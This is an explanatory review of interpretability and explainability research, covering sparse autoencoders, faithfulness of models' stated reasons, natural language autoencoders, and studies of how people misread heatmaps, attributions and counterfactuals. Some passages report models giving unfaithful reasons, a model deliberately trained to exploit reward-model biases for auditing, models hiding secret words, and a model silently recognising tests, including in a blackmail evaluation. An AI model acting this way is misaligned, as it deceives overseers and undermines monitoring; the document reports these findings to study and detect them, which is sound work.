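If the features are real, they should help control a model or predict what it will do. Lamsiyah and colleagues report a benchmark in which researchers made a language model answer in a chosen language. A simple method takes the model's average activity on texts in that language, subtracts its average activity on other texts, and adds the difference to its activity as it writes. This method scored 84.5, while the same calculation with a sparse autoencoder's features scored 42.3. The two methods worked on different layers of the model, so the autoencoder may not account for the whole gap.

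The results of comparisons on classification tasks depend heavily on the baseline. Some researchers found that classifiers using autoencoder features beat classifiers using the model's activity at the last word. Much of this advantage disappeared when others gave the classifiers that used the model's activity a better way to combine it across all the words. Korznikov and colleagues also cite disappointing 2025 results on practical tasks from the benchmark AxBench and from Google DeepMind. By December 2025, DeepMind's interpretability team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and towards practical problems on which they could measure progress, as its members explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

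Success on a practical task would not prove that a feature has its supposed role in the network, either. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an experiment in which editing a direction changed a model's answer through a pathway the network had not used before the edit.

### Do models give their real reasons?

Language models can also explain their answers in words. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes free-text explanations of an answer from a chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before it answers. Readers will usually assume that the considerations given in either one led to the answer.

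Researchers can test a model's stated reasons by adding something to the input that they know will sway the model and checking whether the reasons mention it. Suppose a model answers (C) to a multiple-choice question in 28 of 30 attempts. A researcher then adds "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is (B)" (an example from *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), and the model answers (B) in 25 of 30. If its reasons discuss only the merits of (B), they leave out something that changed the answer. Turpin and colleagues ran such tests in 2023 and gave the result in their paper's title, *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*.

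This test avoids two problems with heatmap metrics. Researchers know at least one true cause of the answer because they planted it, and the altered question is still ordinary text. But a model could learn to mention every hint whether or not it mattered, so researchers also need cases where the hint doesn't change the answer.

The main weakness of tests that use planted hints is that a hint is only one kind of cause. Karvonen and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Hase and Potts of a training method meant to make chains of thought more faithful. The method improved results by 35 percentage points on hints, but by only 2 on a more general set of questions.

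They therefore built a test around behaviour that nobody had planted. An AI agent searches a model's responses to real users' prompts for something unexpected, then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measures how often the behaviour still occurs. In one case, Gemma-3-27B was asked to explain a short program containing a function with two parameters named "max" and "min", and it gave the wrong range for the function's results in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the error occurred in only 1 of 30, so the names had caused most of the errors. A good explanation of the error should allow someone to predict the effect of renaming the parameters.

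By this standard, training models to explain their own behaviour had mixed results. A large model's accuracy at recognising when a hint had determined its answer rose from 59% to 68%, but a small model did not improve. For behaviour that nobody had planted, the trained models' explanations helped weaker models predict the effect of an edit. The explanations' confident, specific predictions were often wrong, which misled stronger models.

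Training the models to answer only yes or no when asked whether a given edit would change their behaviour worked better. But a second model trained on the same data about the first predicted the first model's behaviour just as well as the first model did. The team found no evidence that a model has special access to the causes of its own behaviour. Earlier results on this were mixed, and Karvonen and colleagues also cite a more favourable paper, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), which concludes that models' explanations of themselves help predict what they will do.

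Even with models that write a chain of thought, the agent found many cases in which the cause of a behaviour was hard to predict from the written reasoning. In some of these cases, the reasoning was unfaithful.

Newer models may also write down less of their reasoning. Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has likewise found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A chain of thought could be true in every sentence and still omit most of what led to the answer. Lindsey gives this as a reason to inspect models' internal activity directly.

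### Turning internal activity into text

Some researchers train a language model to read another model's internal activity and write about it. An activation oracle answers questions about the activity, such as what language the text is in. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes the activity without needing a question. Anthropic introduced NLAs in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) and has used them to examine new Claude models before release.

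An NLA consists of two altered copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives the activity at one word, which is a list of numbers, and writes a few paragraphs. The reconstructor receives only those paragraphs and tries to rebuild the numbers. Training rewards the verbaliser when the rebuilt numbers are close to the originals, and teaches the reconstructor to rebuild them more accurately from the text. Both copies are first trained on ordinary summaries, after which they can account for 30% to 40% of the variation in the activity. By the end of training, this rises to between 60% and 80%.

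This reward doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. In some early runs without the practice on summaries, the text turned into gibberish while the reconstruction improved. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that good reconstruction only shows that a text is sufficient to identify the activity. For example, a verbaliser might mention King Jungjong whenever a passage is about Korea's Joseon dynasty, whether or not the passage names him. The reconstructor could learn that "Jungjong" signals the Joseon dynasty and rebuild the activity very well, even when the statement about him is false.

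This objection is sound, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also checked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The reconstructor did almost as well with the altered descriptions, so it was apparently using their ordinary meaning. The descriptions also largely agreed with sparse autoencoder features, though that is weaker support given the results above.

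The researchers then tested whether the model uses what the descriptions mention. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme whose first line ends in "grab it", and the description of its activity at the end of that line already mentioned a rabbit. They rewrote the description to be about a mouse, had the reconstructor turn both versions into activity, and added the difference to the model's own activity. The poem then ended differently about half the time, most often with "mouse" or "house".

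A second experiment makes it less plausible that the researchers had only made the word "mouse" more likely. A user asked for an odd number, but hidden instructions offered a reward for even ones, and the model almost always gave an even number. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, the model gave odd numbers more often than after random changes to its activity. The edit contained no number and worked by changing how the situation was described.

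### False statements in the descriptions

NLA descriptions contain many false statements about the text that the model is processing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could check these statements against the text. General themes were right more often than names or quotations, so the researchers advise reading the descriptions for themes. Statements that recurred over several neighbouring words were also more likely to be true. Claims about the model itself, such as that it suspects a trick, can't be checked this way because there is nothing to compare them with.

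They found that the rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that in other models, standard training made the descriptions more useful for predicting behaviour but also added unsupported details. Chen's alternative rewards a description for narrowing down a range of possible activity instead of matching a single list of numbers. It kept the gains in usefulness and limited the growth in unsupported details.

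In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tried a more direct remedy, using another model to reward true statements and penalise false ones. Using this reward throughout training made the descriptions vague and full of hedges, but using it only briefly at the end made them considerably more accurate with little loss elsewhere. They also found that after the first 100 rounds of training, the descriptions became worse at revealing how the model was solving a mathematics problem, even though reconstruction was still improving.

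### Do the descriptions help an investigator?

Investigators want a description to tell them something that the model's input and output don't already show. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) questioned whether such descriptions reflect the model's own knowledge at all. Bazzani and Mossing have some evidence that they can. They asked Qwen3-8B, a small model, to guess things like a blogger's age group or the period when a book was written. It did better with NLA descriptions of its own activity while reading the text than with the text itself, so the activity contained information that the model could not normally report. A much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, did better still from the text alone.

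NLAs have also done well in tests where researchers planted a secret in the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave AI agents a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had secretly trained to exploit known biases in the system that scored its answers, for example by putting chocolate in recipes. Agents with an NLA could work out why the model behaved this way without seeing its training data, while sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. When the agents could search the documents that had taught the model about the biases, the search worked well and the NLA gave no benefit. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), NLAs recovered most of the secret words that researchers had trained models to hide, but were worse than the best existing methods at detecting a broader kind of misbehaviour.

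The results are much worse for behaviour that nobody planted. Karvonen and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript of a model's behaviour and an edit to the prompt, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. In some runs Claude could also use an activation oracle, an NLA or a sparse autoencoder. None of these tools improved its predictions. The team got the same result with predictors from OpenAI and Google, and after an overnight automated search for better ways to use the tools.

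The tools did change individual predictions, but they made some worse and others better. Their output usually included both the behaviour and the part of the prompt that mattered, but not that the second caused the first. For edits that changed the behaviour, the NLA's output included this causal link in only 0.6% of cases. A planted secret is easier to find because it shows up as something out of place, such as a word that appears nowhere in the prompt. The cause of a natural behaviour is already in the prompt, along with many other possible causes.

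The activity may not contain the missing information. Bazzani and Mossing tested whether NLAs could show that a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer, and neither longer training nor their improvements to the method raised the score. But Karvonen and colleagues let the predictor read the activity, not change it. Changing it, as in the rabbit experiment, would have been too similar to running the edit and looking at the result.

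### Does a tool for discovery need the same tests?

Many researchers who build these tools would answer that the tools are meant for scientists, who can check what they find. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw from NLA descriptions that the model was treating the user as a Russian speaker long before it answered. They suspected faulty training data, and then found examples in which someone had translated the questions into English but not the answers. The descriptions could have been wrong in many details without affecting this result. Lamsiyah and colleagues accept that sparse autoencoders can be useful for exploring a model even where simpler methods are better at a task chosen in advance. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, present a new method for reading concepts from a model's activity,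 and ask readers to treat their results like remarks by a colleague at a lab meeting.

This is a good reason not to demand that every sentence be true, but a discovery tool should still help people find things they would not find as easily without it. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four published cases in which an NLA had suggested the cause of a behaviour, including the Russian answers. In each case, Claude Opus could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone. A tool may still save an investigator time by showing which of several guesses to check first. Researchers can measure that by giving the same problem to investigators with and without the tool, as in the experiment with the altered Haiku model, where the NLA did help.

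The defence does not apply to people who cannot check the explanation. A bank customer given an NLA description as the reason for a refusal could not search the training data or alter the model's activity, so she would need to know how often such statements are true.

It also works only partly for monitoring. Lindsey wants researchers to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's internal activity to catch misbehaviour as it happens. Someone can investigate when a monitor raises an alarm, but probably nobody will when it doesn't, so researchers need to know how much misbehaviour it misses.

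Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have some evidence on this from a study of whether Claude Opus 4.6 realised it was being tested. They sampled 50 words from each response and looked for signs of this in the NLA descriptions. On 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of the responses showed such signs, and in 7 of those 10 the model never wrote that it suspected a test. As expected, the signs became more common when the researchers changed the model's activity to make it more suspicious, and rarer when they made it less suspicious. But in an evaluation that gave the model a chance to blackmail an engineer, the NLA detected suspicion less often than the model stated it. The sample usually missed the short passage where the model wrote about its suspicion, and even the descriptions for words right next to that passage did not mention the suspicion.

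## What do people add when an explanation leaves something out?

An explanation can match the model and still mislead, because it leaves most of the model out. Readers sometimes notice that the information they want is missing, but often they fill the gap with their own assumptions and take what they added as part of the explanation. The refused applicant in the first section did this when she assumed that a statement about her balance would still hold at a lower income. Her conclusion was outside the explanation's scope, which is the set of conclusions it can support.

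### What a heatmap leaves to the viewer

*CheXNet* (2017) introduced a neural network that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. In the researchers' comparison, it outperformed practising radiologists. A radiologist captioned several of the network's heatmaps, writing in one caption that the model "correctly detects the airspace disease" (areas where something other than air fills the lung) in two parts of a patient's lungs.

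Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic match*, discuss another X-ray from the same paper, which the model gave an 85% probability of pneumonia. They point out that we don't know whether the model uses the same features we recognise in a highlighted area. An area with diseased lung also contains ribs, blood vessels and the grain of the image, and sometimes the edge of the heart. The model could be using any of these, or a pattern that has no name. The heatmap shows only the location, so viewers who conclude that the model found the disease have added that themselves, probably because disease is what a doctor would look for.

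*Designing Interpretable ML System to Enhance Trust in Healthcare* (2023) describes an "interpretability gap", in which people have to work out what an explanation means and tend to do so in the model's favour, by assuming that it used the feature they find important. The review treats this as confirmation bias, the tendency to read evidence as support for what one already believes. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) brought the gap into the debate about medical AI in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*.

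In a typical case, *Self-supervised deep convolutional neural network for chest X-ray classification* (2021), some areas highlighted in the heatmaps covered cloudy patches in the lungs, and the researchers wrote that radiologists look for the same signs the network used. Other highlighted areas lay outside the lungs, which the researchers attributed to probable mistakes by the heatmap method or the network. They may be right about both, but the network may also have relied on something outside the lungs, such as a printed label. *EpistoNet*, a paper on a model for detecting COVID-19, likewise says it is "obvious" from a heatmap that the model focuses on cloudy patches.

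An example that Cinà and colleagues take from Rudin shows that the location a heatmap marks establishes little on its own. In a photograph of a Siberian husky, the heatmap of the evidence for "Siberian husky" marks the dog's snout and paw, which seems sensible. The heatmap of the evidence for "transverse flute" in the same photograph looks almost identical.

Cinà and colleagues sketch a way to check what a heatmap means. Suppose a viewer thinks the heatmap for a picture of a dog highlights the dog's tail. A researcher would check whether similar heatmaps from other pictures also highlight tails, and whether pictures of animals with tails produce similar heatmaps. If either check fails, the viewer's reading is wrong or incomplete. As of 2023, Cinà and colleagues had not turned this into a working test.

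Explanations that highlight words in a text leave out something similar. *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that users may read the same explanation differently depending on what they know and expect, but it didn't test this.

Cinà and colleagues argue that the problem is specific to data such as images, in which a single pixel means nothing by itself. If an attribution for a table of patient data ranks systolic blood pressure first, a doctor knows what the score refers to. But the score doesn't show whether blood pressure mattered on its own or only in combination with other features. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) points out the same gap in heatmaps. According to *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, people also understand every explanation in contrast to some alternative, whether or not anyone has stated it.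 The refused applicant could easily read her attribution as a comparison with people who got the loan, although it compares her with the average applicant.

### Ersatz understanding

In *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021) object, as Rudin does, that post-hoc explanations of medical AI only approximate the model and may give reasons that aren't the model's. Doctors who read these explanations can wrongly think they understand the model better, which Babic and colleagues call "ersatz understanding".

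Babic and colleagues expect readers to add their own errors by combining an explanation with what they already believe and turning it into a misleading story. A deceptively simple explanation can also make readers overconfident. Babic and colleagues would therefore prefer regulators to put more weight on clinical trials, which can show how well a device works when its intended users operate it. They make an exception for decisions in which fairness is central, such as who gets a scarce dialysis machine, and recommend readable models for those. They also see no problem with researchers using approximate explanations to generate hypotheses to test.

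The article by Babic and colleagues is a commentary and doesn't measure how often people misread explanations. It also doesn't settle how much misunderstanding would remain if the explanations were accurate. They mention that people can misunderstand even a simple, readable model, but they direct their criticism at approximations.

### Correct explanations, wrong conclusions

Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested how people interpret explanations that are certain to match the model. Earlier experiments had misled people with placebos or with explanations built to hide a model's unfairness. Xuan and colleagues instead used a decision tree and a logistic regression, both simple enough for them to verify every explanation. A logistic regression adds up weighted inputs, as the loan formula does, and turns the total into a probability. Both models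 used measurements such as glucose, body mass index (BMI) and age to predict whether a person's risk of a chronic disease was high or low.

The team recruited 200 people in the UK through an online platform. Each saw four kinds of explanation for one of the models, with a different disease and patient each time so that nobody could carry information over. For every explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation gave enough information to show whether one statement was true or false. It was relevant to the other statement but not sufficient to judge it, so the right answer was "cannot infer".

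| What people saw | Example of a statement it could not settle | Right about the information it contained | Recognised that information was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bar chart of how important each input is to the model overall | Raising BMI and insulin would raise the predicted risk | 68% | about 20% |
| Map of how one person's result changes with two inputs | These two inputs matter most for this person | 85% | about 24% |
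| Counterfactual that changes two inputs | These two inputs matter most for this person | 53% | 39% |
| The whole model, as a tree or a formula | Blood pressure matters most for this person | 50% | about 27% |

The team reports the 39% directly, and the other three figures in that column follow from the coefficients of its statistical model.

For three of the four kinds of explanation, people recognised missing information less than a third of the time, which is worse than picking answers at random. Since the explanations were correct, the errors must have come from how people read them.

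In the bar chart for the logistic regression, the length of each bar depended on the size of the input's weight but not its sign. If we changed the weight of age in the loan formula from 1 to −1, the bar for age would stay the same, although being older would now lower the score. Most participants still gave a definite answer about whether higher values would raise the risk. The chart didn't contain that information, though they probably had good reason to expect a high BMI to be unhealthy.

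On average, participants chose "cannot infer" for 1.9 of their eight statements, although it was correct for four. Combined with the table's figures, this means they chose it for about 28% of the statements where it was correct and 19% of those where it wasn't. They seem to have avoided the answer in general, and were only slightly more likely to choose it when the information was missing.

Xuan and colleagues' statistics only partly support their conclusion that the easier an explanation is to understand, the more it misleads. Counterfactuals, which participants found harder to understand than the bar chart and the map, led to significantly less over-reading. But participants found the whole model hardest, and they over-read it about as much as the bar chart and the map, with no significant difference. People who better understood the information in the explanations were also not significantly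 better or worse at noticing what was missing.

Counterfactuals may have done better because they looked incomplete. Participants rated them the least detailed of the four, and people may be more willing to answer "cannot infer" when an explanation seems incomplete. The statements also differed between explanations, and each participant judged only one statement of each kind per explanation, so the wording could account for some of the differences in results.

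Participants who saw explanations of the decision tree were less likely to notice that information was missing than those who saw explanations of the logistic regression. Xuan and colleagues suggest that people misread models more often when the models seem easy to understand. Some participants apparently assumed that the input at the top of the tree was the most important, which is not always true.

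### Confidence and the illusion of explanatory depth

Participants also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. For answers about information the explanations contained, their average confidence was 72, and they were right 64% of the time. For answers about information the explanations left out, their confidence fell only to 67, although they were right about 28% of the time.

When the explanation contained the relevant information, people who answered correctly were more confident than people who answered wrongly. But when that information was missing, people who over-read the bar chart or the whole model were more confident than those who saw that it couldn't settle the statement. The difference was not significant for the map or the counterfactual. Part of the effect may come from the answer itself, since someone who has just said "cannot infer" may hesitate to claim much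 confidence.

In 2002 the psychologists Rozenblit and Keil described a broader form of this overconfidence, the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believe they understand a topic far more deeply than they do. A man who locks his door every day may feel sure he knows how the lock works until someone asks him to explain it.

Chromik, Eiband and colleagues tested in 2021 whether AI explanations produce the same illusion. They used attributions for single decisions, with contributions that add up, as in the loan example. According to a summary by Xuan and colleagues, users overestimated how much they had learned about the model and assumed that information about one decision applied to the model in general.

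The refused applicant could make this mistake with her own attribution, which is correct for her but shows little about anyone else. Her age contributed most, so she might conclude that the bank cares more about age than about money. But under the same formula, age would contribute zero for an applicant of 46, the average age.

Gap-filling could help produce the illusion, because readers who have supplied the missing part no longer notice that it is missing. Neither experiment shows this directly. To show it, researchers need to hear how people reach their conclusions.

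### Nine people and a credit limit

Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, interviewed nine people for 70 to 90 minutes each. All had applied for a credit card before, and none had formal training in machine learning. They learned about Alex, an applicant who wanted a higher credit limit and had received a score of 31 from a neural network with six inputs. They then saw three explanations of his score, one at a time:

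- a SHAP attribution
- a counterfactual
- individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves, each of which plots how Alex's score would change if one input varied and the others stayed the same

Participants had two minutes with each explanation, then answered four questions using only that explanation and described how they reached their answers. No single explanation had enough information to answer all four. The table shows how many of the nine participants drew a conclusion the researchers judged unsupported.

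| Question | SHAP attribution | Counterfactual | ICE curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which three inputs had the biggest impact on the score? | Supported | 7 | 9 |
| Did an input's current value raise or lower the score? | Supported | 4 | 6 |
| Would a higher value raise or lower the score? | 4 | 1 | Supported |
| What could Alex change to score 50? | 3 | Supported | Supported |

Seven of the nine thought that the inputs in the counterfactual must be the ones that had mattered most. This doesn't follow, because in the loan example a larger balance would have got the applicant her loan even though her balance contributed least to her low score. In the 2023 experiment, 61% of participants made a similar mistake by giving a definite answer when asked whether the two inputs in a counterfactual were the most influential.

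All nine judged importance from the shape or size of the ICE curves. One participant said that the rate of on-time payments "has the steepest curve so it affected the current result the most". In the loan example, the curves would be straight lines, and the line for balance would be steeper because each extra $1,000 adds 2 points for balance and only 1 for income. But income contributed −10 to the applicant's score and balance −6, because her income was further below the average.

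Four participants used the attribution to predict what would happen if an input went up. One reasoned that three inputs had contributed negatively, so "their values were low and we need to increase them". This reasoning works for the loan formula because every weight is positive. But suppose the bank also took off 3 points for each existing loan, and the applicant had four when the average was two. Her existing loans would contribute −6. By the participant's reasoning, she should take out more loans, which would lower her score further.

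All nine also assumed that Alex's ICE curves would apply to other applicants. This assumption again holds for the loan formula, where an extra $1,000 in the bank adds 2 points to anyone's score, but in a neural network the same change can affect the output differently for different people.

The researchers write that participants rarely concluded that information was unavailable, but their table shows unsupported conclusions in only 34 of the 63 cases where one was possible. Nearly half of these involved ranking the inputs by importance. The interview format may also have encouraged guessing, because a question such as "Which three features had the biggest impact?" implies that there is an answer. The interview format can't explain the results of the 2023 experiment, in which "cannot infer" was one of three options on the screen.

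### Leaky explanations

Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi call such explanations "leaky", after the software development term "leaky abstraction". A leaky abstraction is a tool that hides its inner workings to be easier to use, but people sometimes need to know what it hides to use it correctly. Similarly, an attribution doesn't show which comparison produced the scores, and an ICE curve doesn't show that the method held every other input fixed.

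Often the hidden details don't matter. The refused applicant can find out which input pulled her furthest below the average without knowing how SHAP works. But if she wants to know what to change, she needs to know that the scores depend on a comparison and don't take the pass mark into account. The table of scores leaves this out, so she may assume instead that the input with the largest negative score is the one to change.

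On this account, the same table can be adequate for one question and leaky for another, so limited scope alone doesn't make an explanation leaky. Readers' biases may affect which assumption they make, but the assumption only matters because the explanation leaves out the detail that would correct it.

The interviews support this idea better than the questionnaire could, because participants described their assumptions. But they did so after giving each answer, and some may have thought of a reason only when the interviewer asked for one. The idea also came from these nine interviews, so they aren't an independent test of it.

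### Why more explanations did not correct the errors

If people guess because information is missing, the obvious remedy is to provide it, as Xuan and colleagues suggested in 2023. They doubted that listing an explanation's limits would work, because an explanation leaves out too many things to list. They proposed combining explanations that cover one another's gaps, such as a chart of each input's importance next to a counterfactual, so that nobody has to guess which inputs matter most.

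In the interviews, participants next saw all three explanations of Alex's score side by side. Together, these answered all four questions, but participants did not reliably revise their earlier conclusions. They tended to settle on one explanation they liked and use it for everything. One participant ranked the inputs from the ICE curves, saw that the attribution seemed to match, and took this as proof that the curves showed importance. Another relied on the curves alone after failing to make sense of the increases and decreases in the attribution.

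Agreement between two explanations can easily be a coincidence. In the loan example, the line for balance is steeper than the line for income. If the attribution compared the applicant with the average successful applicant, balance would also contribute most, at −22, and she would seem to have confirmed that a steeper line means a more important feature. If it compared her with the average applicant, balance would contribute least.

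Participants then asked a chatbot their own questions, and it replied with whichever explanation could answer them. This made the right information easier to find, but many misunderstandings remained. One participant read the attribution and still thought the inputs in the counterfactual were the important ones. Another was confused that the ranking of inputs for the whole model differed from the ranking for Alex, because the chatbot hadn't explained that the two rankings described different things.

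Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi conclude that answering someone's question and correcting a misreading are separate tasks. A new explanation can supply the right answer without showing why the old one could not. This fits the cases they describe, but they don't count how many participants corrected themselves at each stage. The interviews therefore show only that errors can persist when the right information is available. A later section describes how the same researchers tried to correct such errors in a trial with 316 people.

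### Is it wrong to guess?

At least one inference that the researchers marked as unsupported was reasonable. A participant thought that Alex's number of loans had helped his score because it lay at the peak of the ICE curve. With everything else unchanged, any other number of loans would have given him a lower score, so it makes sense to say that the number helped him, even if SHAP, which averages over many combinations of inputs, could give it a negative contribution.

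The researchers' own answer key also assumes that the inputs don't interact. They accepted answers in which participants added up the effects from several ICE curves to work out how Alex could reach a score of 50. Each curve varies one input while the others stay fixed, so the sum is unreliable when inputs interact, as they often do in a neural network.

Guesses based on outside knowledge can be reasonable too. A high BMI makes diabetes more likely, and a model that predicts diabetes well has probably learned this. A participant who answered that a higher BMI would raise the predicted risk may have been right about the model. The 2023 experiment counted this answer as wrong because it tested what people could conclude from the explanation alone. Its results therefore show how well people know the limits of an explanation, not how often they form false beliefs about the model.

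Both studies also involved mostly laypeople. In the 2023 experiment, 79% of participants had little or no knowledge of machine learning, and those with more education recognised missing information somewhat more often. Neither study required participants to act on their conclusions or face consequences for mistakes.

Still, a sensible guess can defeat the purpose of an explanation when someone is checking a model for faults. Suppose a model has learned from faulty data that a high BMI lowers the risk of diabetes. Its bar chart would look the same as a sound model's. A doctor who assumed the long bar for BMI meant a higher risk would be right about diabetes and would approve the faulty model.

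## Can we predict what people will read into an explanation?

The interviews in the previous section revealed people's assumptions only after they had drawn their conclusions. If those assumptions follow a pattern, researchers could predict a misreading before anyone sees the explanation. Several teams have tried this using psychological theories of how people judge similarity, predict one another's behaviour and remember examples.

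### Comparing a heatmap with one's own

Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, propose a theory of how people read heatmaps over photographs. They suggest that people who know nothing about an AI expect it to decide as they would. When these people see a heatmap, they compare it with the ones they would have drawn to justify each possible answer, and lean towards the answer whose drawing it resembles more. For two possible answers, A and B, this gives

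new belief in A = (old belief in A × fit of A) ÷ (old belief in A × fit of A + old belief in B × fit of B)

fit = e^(−λ × (1 − similarity))

The first line is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence. The second comes from Shepard's law of generalisation (1987), under which people's willingness to extend what they know about one thing to another falls roughly exponentially as the difference between the two grows. The number λ sets how fast it falls. Similarity is 1 when two maps highlight the same pixels in the same proportions, and 0 when they don't overlap.

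In one of Yang and colleagues' trials, people expected the AI to answer "toaster", but it had answered "quill". Suppose the photograph shows a toaster with a thin, shiny object next to it. A viewer would mark only the toaster to justify "toaster" and only the thin object to justify "quill". The AI's heatmap gives the toaster 0.75, the thin object 1 and the background 0. The similarities are then

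toaster: 0.75 ÷ √(0.75² + 1²) = 0.6

quill: 1 ÷ √(0.75² + 1²) = 0.8

If λ is 5, the fits are 0.135 for "toaster" and 0.368 for "quill". A viewer who at first thought "quill" only 30% likely would now believe in it to the extent of

(0.3 × 0.368) ÷ (0.3 × 0.368 + 0.7 × 0.135) = 0.54

If she would have marked the same area for both answers, as she might for two similar breeds of dog, the heatmap would fit both equally well and would not change her mind. The formula doesn't include faithfulness, so on this theory a heatmap from a faulty method is just as persuasive as a faithful one if it looks like something the viewer would have drawn.

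### How well the theory did

Yang and colleagues preregistered their test, fixing their hypotheses and analysis before collecting data. They used 89 photographs. An image classifier had labelled 30 of them correctly and 59 wrongly. For each photograph, participants chose which of two labels the AI had given it. Forty-one people did this without heatmaps, and their answers supplied the "old beliefs" in the formula. Another 46 did it with heatmaps. A further 137 drew the areas that would justify one label or the other, so λ was the only part of the formula left to fit to the data.

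Without heatmaps, people expected the AI to give the correct label 73% of the time, although it had done so for only a third of the photographs. This fits the idea that people project their own judgement onto the AI, but they may just have thought image classifiers are accurate. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) provides separate evidence for projection. Its laboratory experiment ruled out every version of the researchers' model in which people did not project their own choices onto a generative AI.

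The table shows how often people correctly predicted the AI's label, along with what the theory predicted for the group that saw heatmaps:

| | Without heatmap | With heatmap | Theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI was wrong | 33% | 47% | 45% |
| AI was right | 86% | 83% | 84% |

All six preregistered hypotheses held. The theory predicted people's answers better than either a version that ignored the heatmaps or one that compared them pixel by pixel. It also worked for bad explanations, which matters because 33 of the 89 heatmaps made people's predictions worse.

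Across the photographs, the theory's predictions had a correlation of 0.86 with people's actual performance, in an analysis that Yang and colleagues had not preregistered. This figure makes the theory look better at predicting the effect of heatmaps than it is, because the theory starts from the answers of people who saw no heatmap, and those answers alone separate most of the photographs the AI got right from those it got wrong. Comparing the theory with the version that ignored the heatmaps is fairer. The full theory's predictions were reliably more accurate, but the improvement was small (0.014 in average squared error, for beliefs measured from 0 to 1).

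The theory also describes an average viewer. The team excluded 95 of the 160 people who drew areas for the correct labels, because their drawings differed too much from the consensus. Many of them probably weren't paying attention, but some may have seen the photographs differently. If so, the theory would predict that they read the heatmaps differently too.

### What an alien could learn from an explanation

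People's own beliefs can distort what they read into an explanation, but Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) argue in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* that without those beliefs, explanations would be useless for some of their main purposes. They call these beliefs "intuition", which covers anything a person knows or believes about the task, whether or not it is true. They also distinguish between understanding what the model will answer, what the right answer is, and when the model is wrong.

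In their example, an alien who doesn't understand human language sorts texts by topic with a model's help. An explanation highlights the word "basketball". The alien can learn that the model associates this string of characters with sport, and so better predict the model's answers. But it can't tell whether texts containing the string really are about sport, or whether the model is wrong this time.

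Explanation methods use only the input and the model. In their formal argument, Chen and colleagues assume that the model's answer is already its best possible guess, so an explanation adds no information about the right answer beyond the model's answer. Someone who knows nothing about the task can do no better than accept that answer. A person and a model together can therefore outperform the model alone only if the person contributes some intuition.

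This is convincing for making decisions but less convincing for judging how likely a decision is to be wrong. If a full set of contributions shows that a loan application passed by half a point, even the alien might suspect that such narrow passes are wrong more often than clear ones. It would have no reason to reverse the decision, but it would know to have the narrow passes checked.

When people read an explanation, intuition helps them judge whether an input should matter and whether it pushes the result in the right direction, but either judgment can be wrong. Chen and colleagues discuss a model for detecting fake hotel reviews that treats the word "Chicago" as important. The word does help, because the fake reviews in this dataset were about hotels in Chicago, and people who invent a stay are less likely to name a particular street or neighbourhood. But most readers would think the word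 irrelevant and distrust the model. Chen and colleagues suggest telling readers how often the model is right when "Chicago" is important, so that they don't have to rely on intuition alone.

### Young people with master's degrees

Chen and colleagues then ran an experiment with 242 adults in the United States. Participants judged whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, with help from what looked like an AI. It gave an answer and showed whether age or education had mattered more. The researchers had invented the answers and explanations so they could control them. Each participant saw eight profiles, either all of young people with a master's degree or all of people in their late forties who had only finished middle school. For 106 of the participants, the labels "feature A" and "feature B" replaced the names of the inputs, age and education.

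People who saw the anonymous features agreed with the AI 71% of the time, compared with 54% for those who saw the real names. Chen and colleagues conclude that people rely too much on AI when they have no intuition. But half of the AI's answers were deliberately implausible, such as a low income for someone with a master's degree, and only people who saw the real names could notice this. The next table covers the 70 people who believed that education matters more than age and that income rises with both.

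| AI's answer | Input the explanation named | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Education | 91% |
| Plausible | Age | 84% |
| Implausible | Education | 22% |
| Implausible | Age | 25% |

These people accepted 87% of the plausible answers, while the anonymous group accepted 71% of answers overall. Intuition made these people more selective, but if every answer had been plausible, they might well have relied on the AI more than the anonymous group did.

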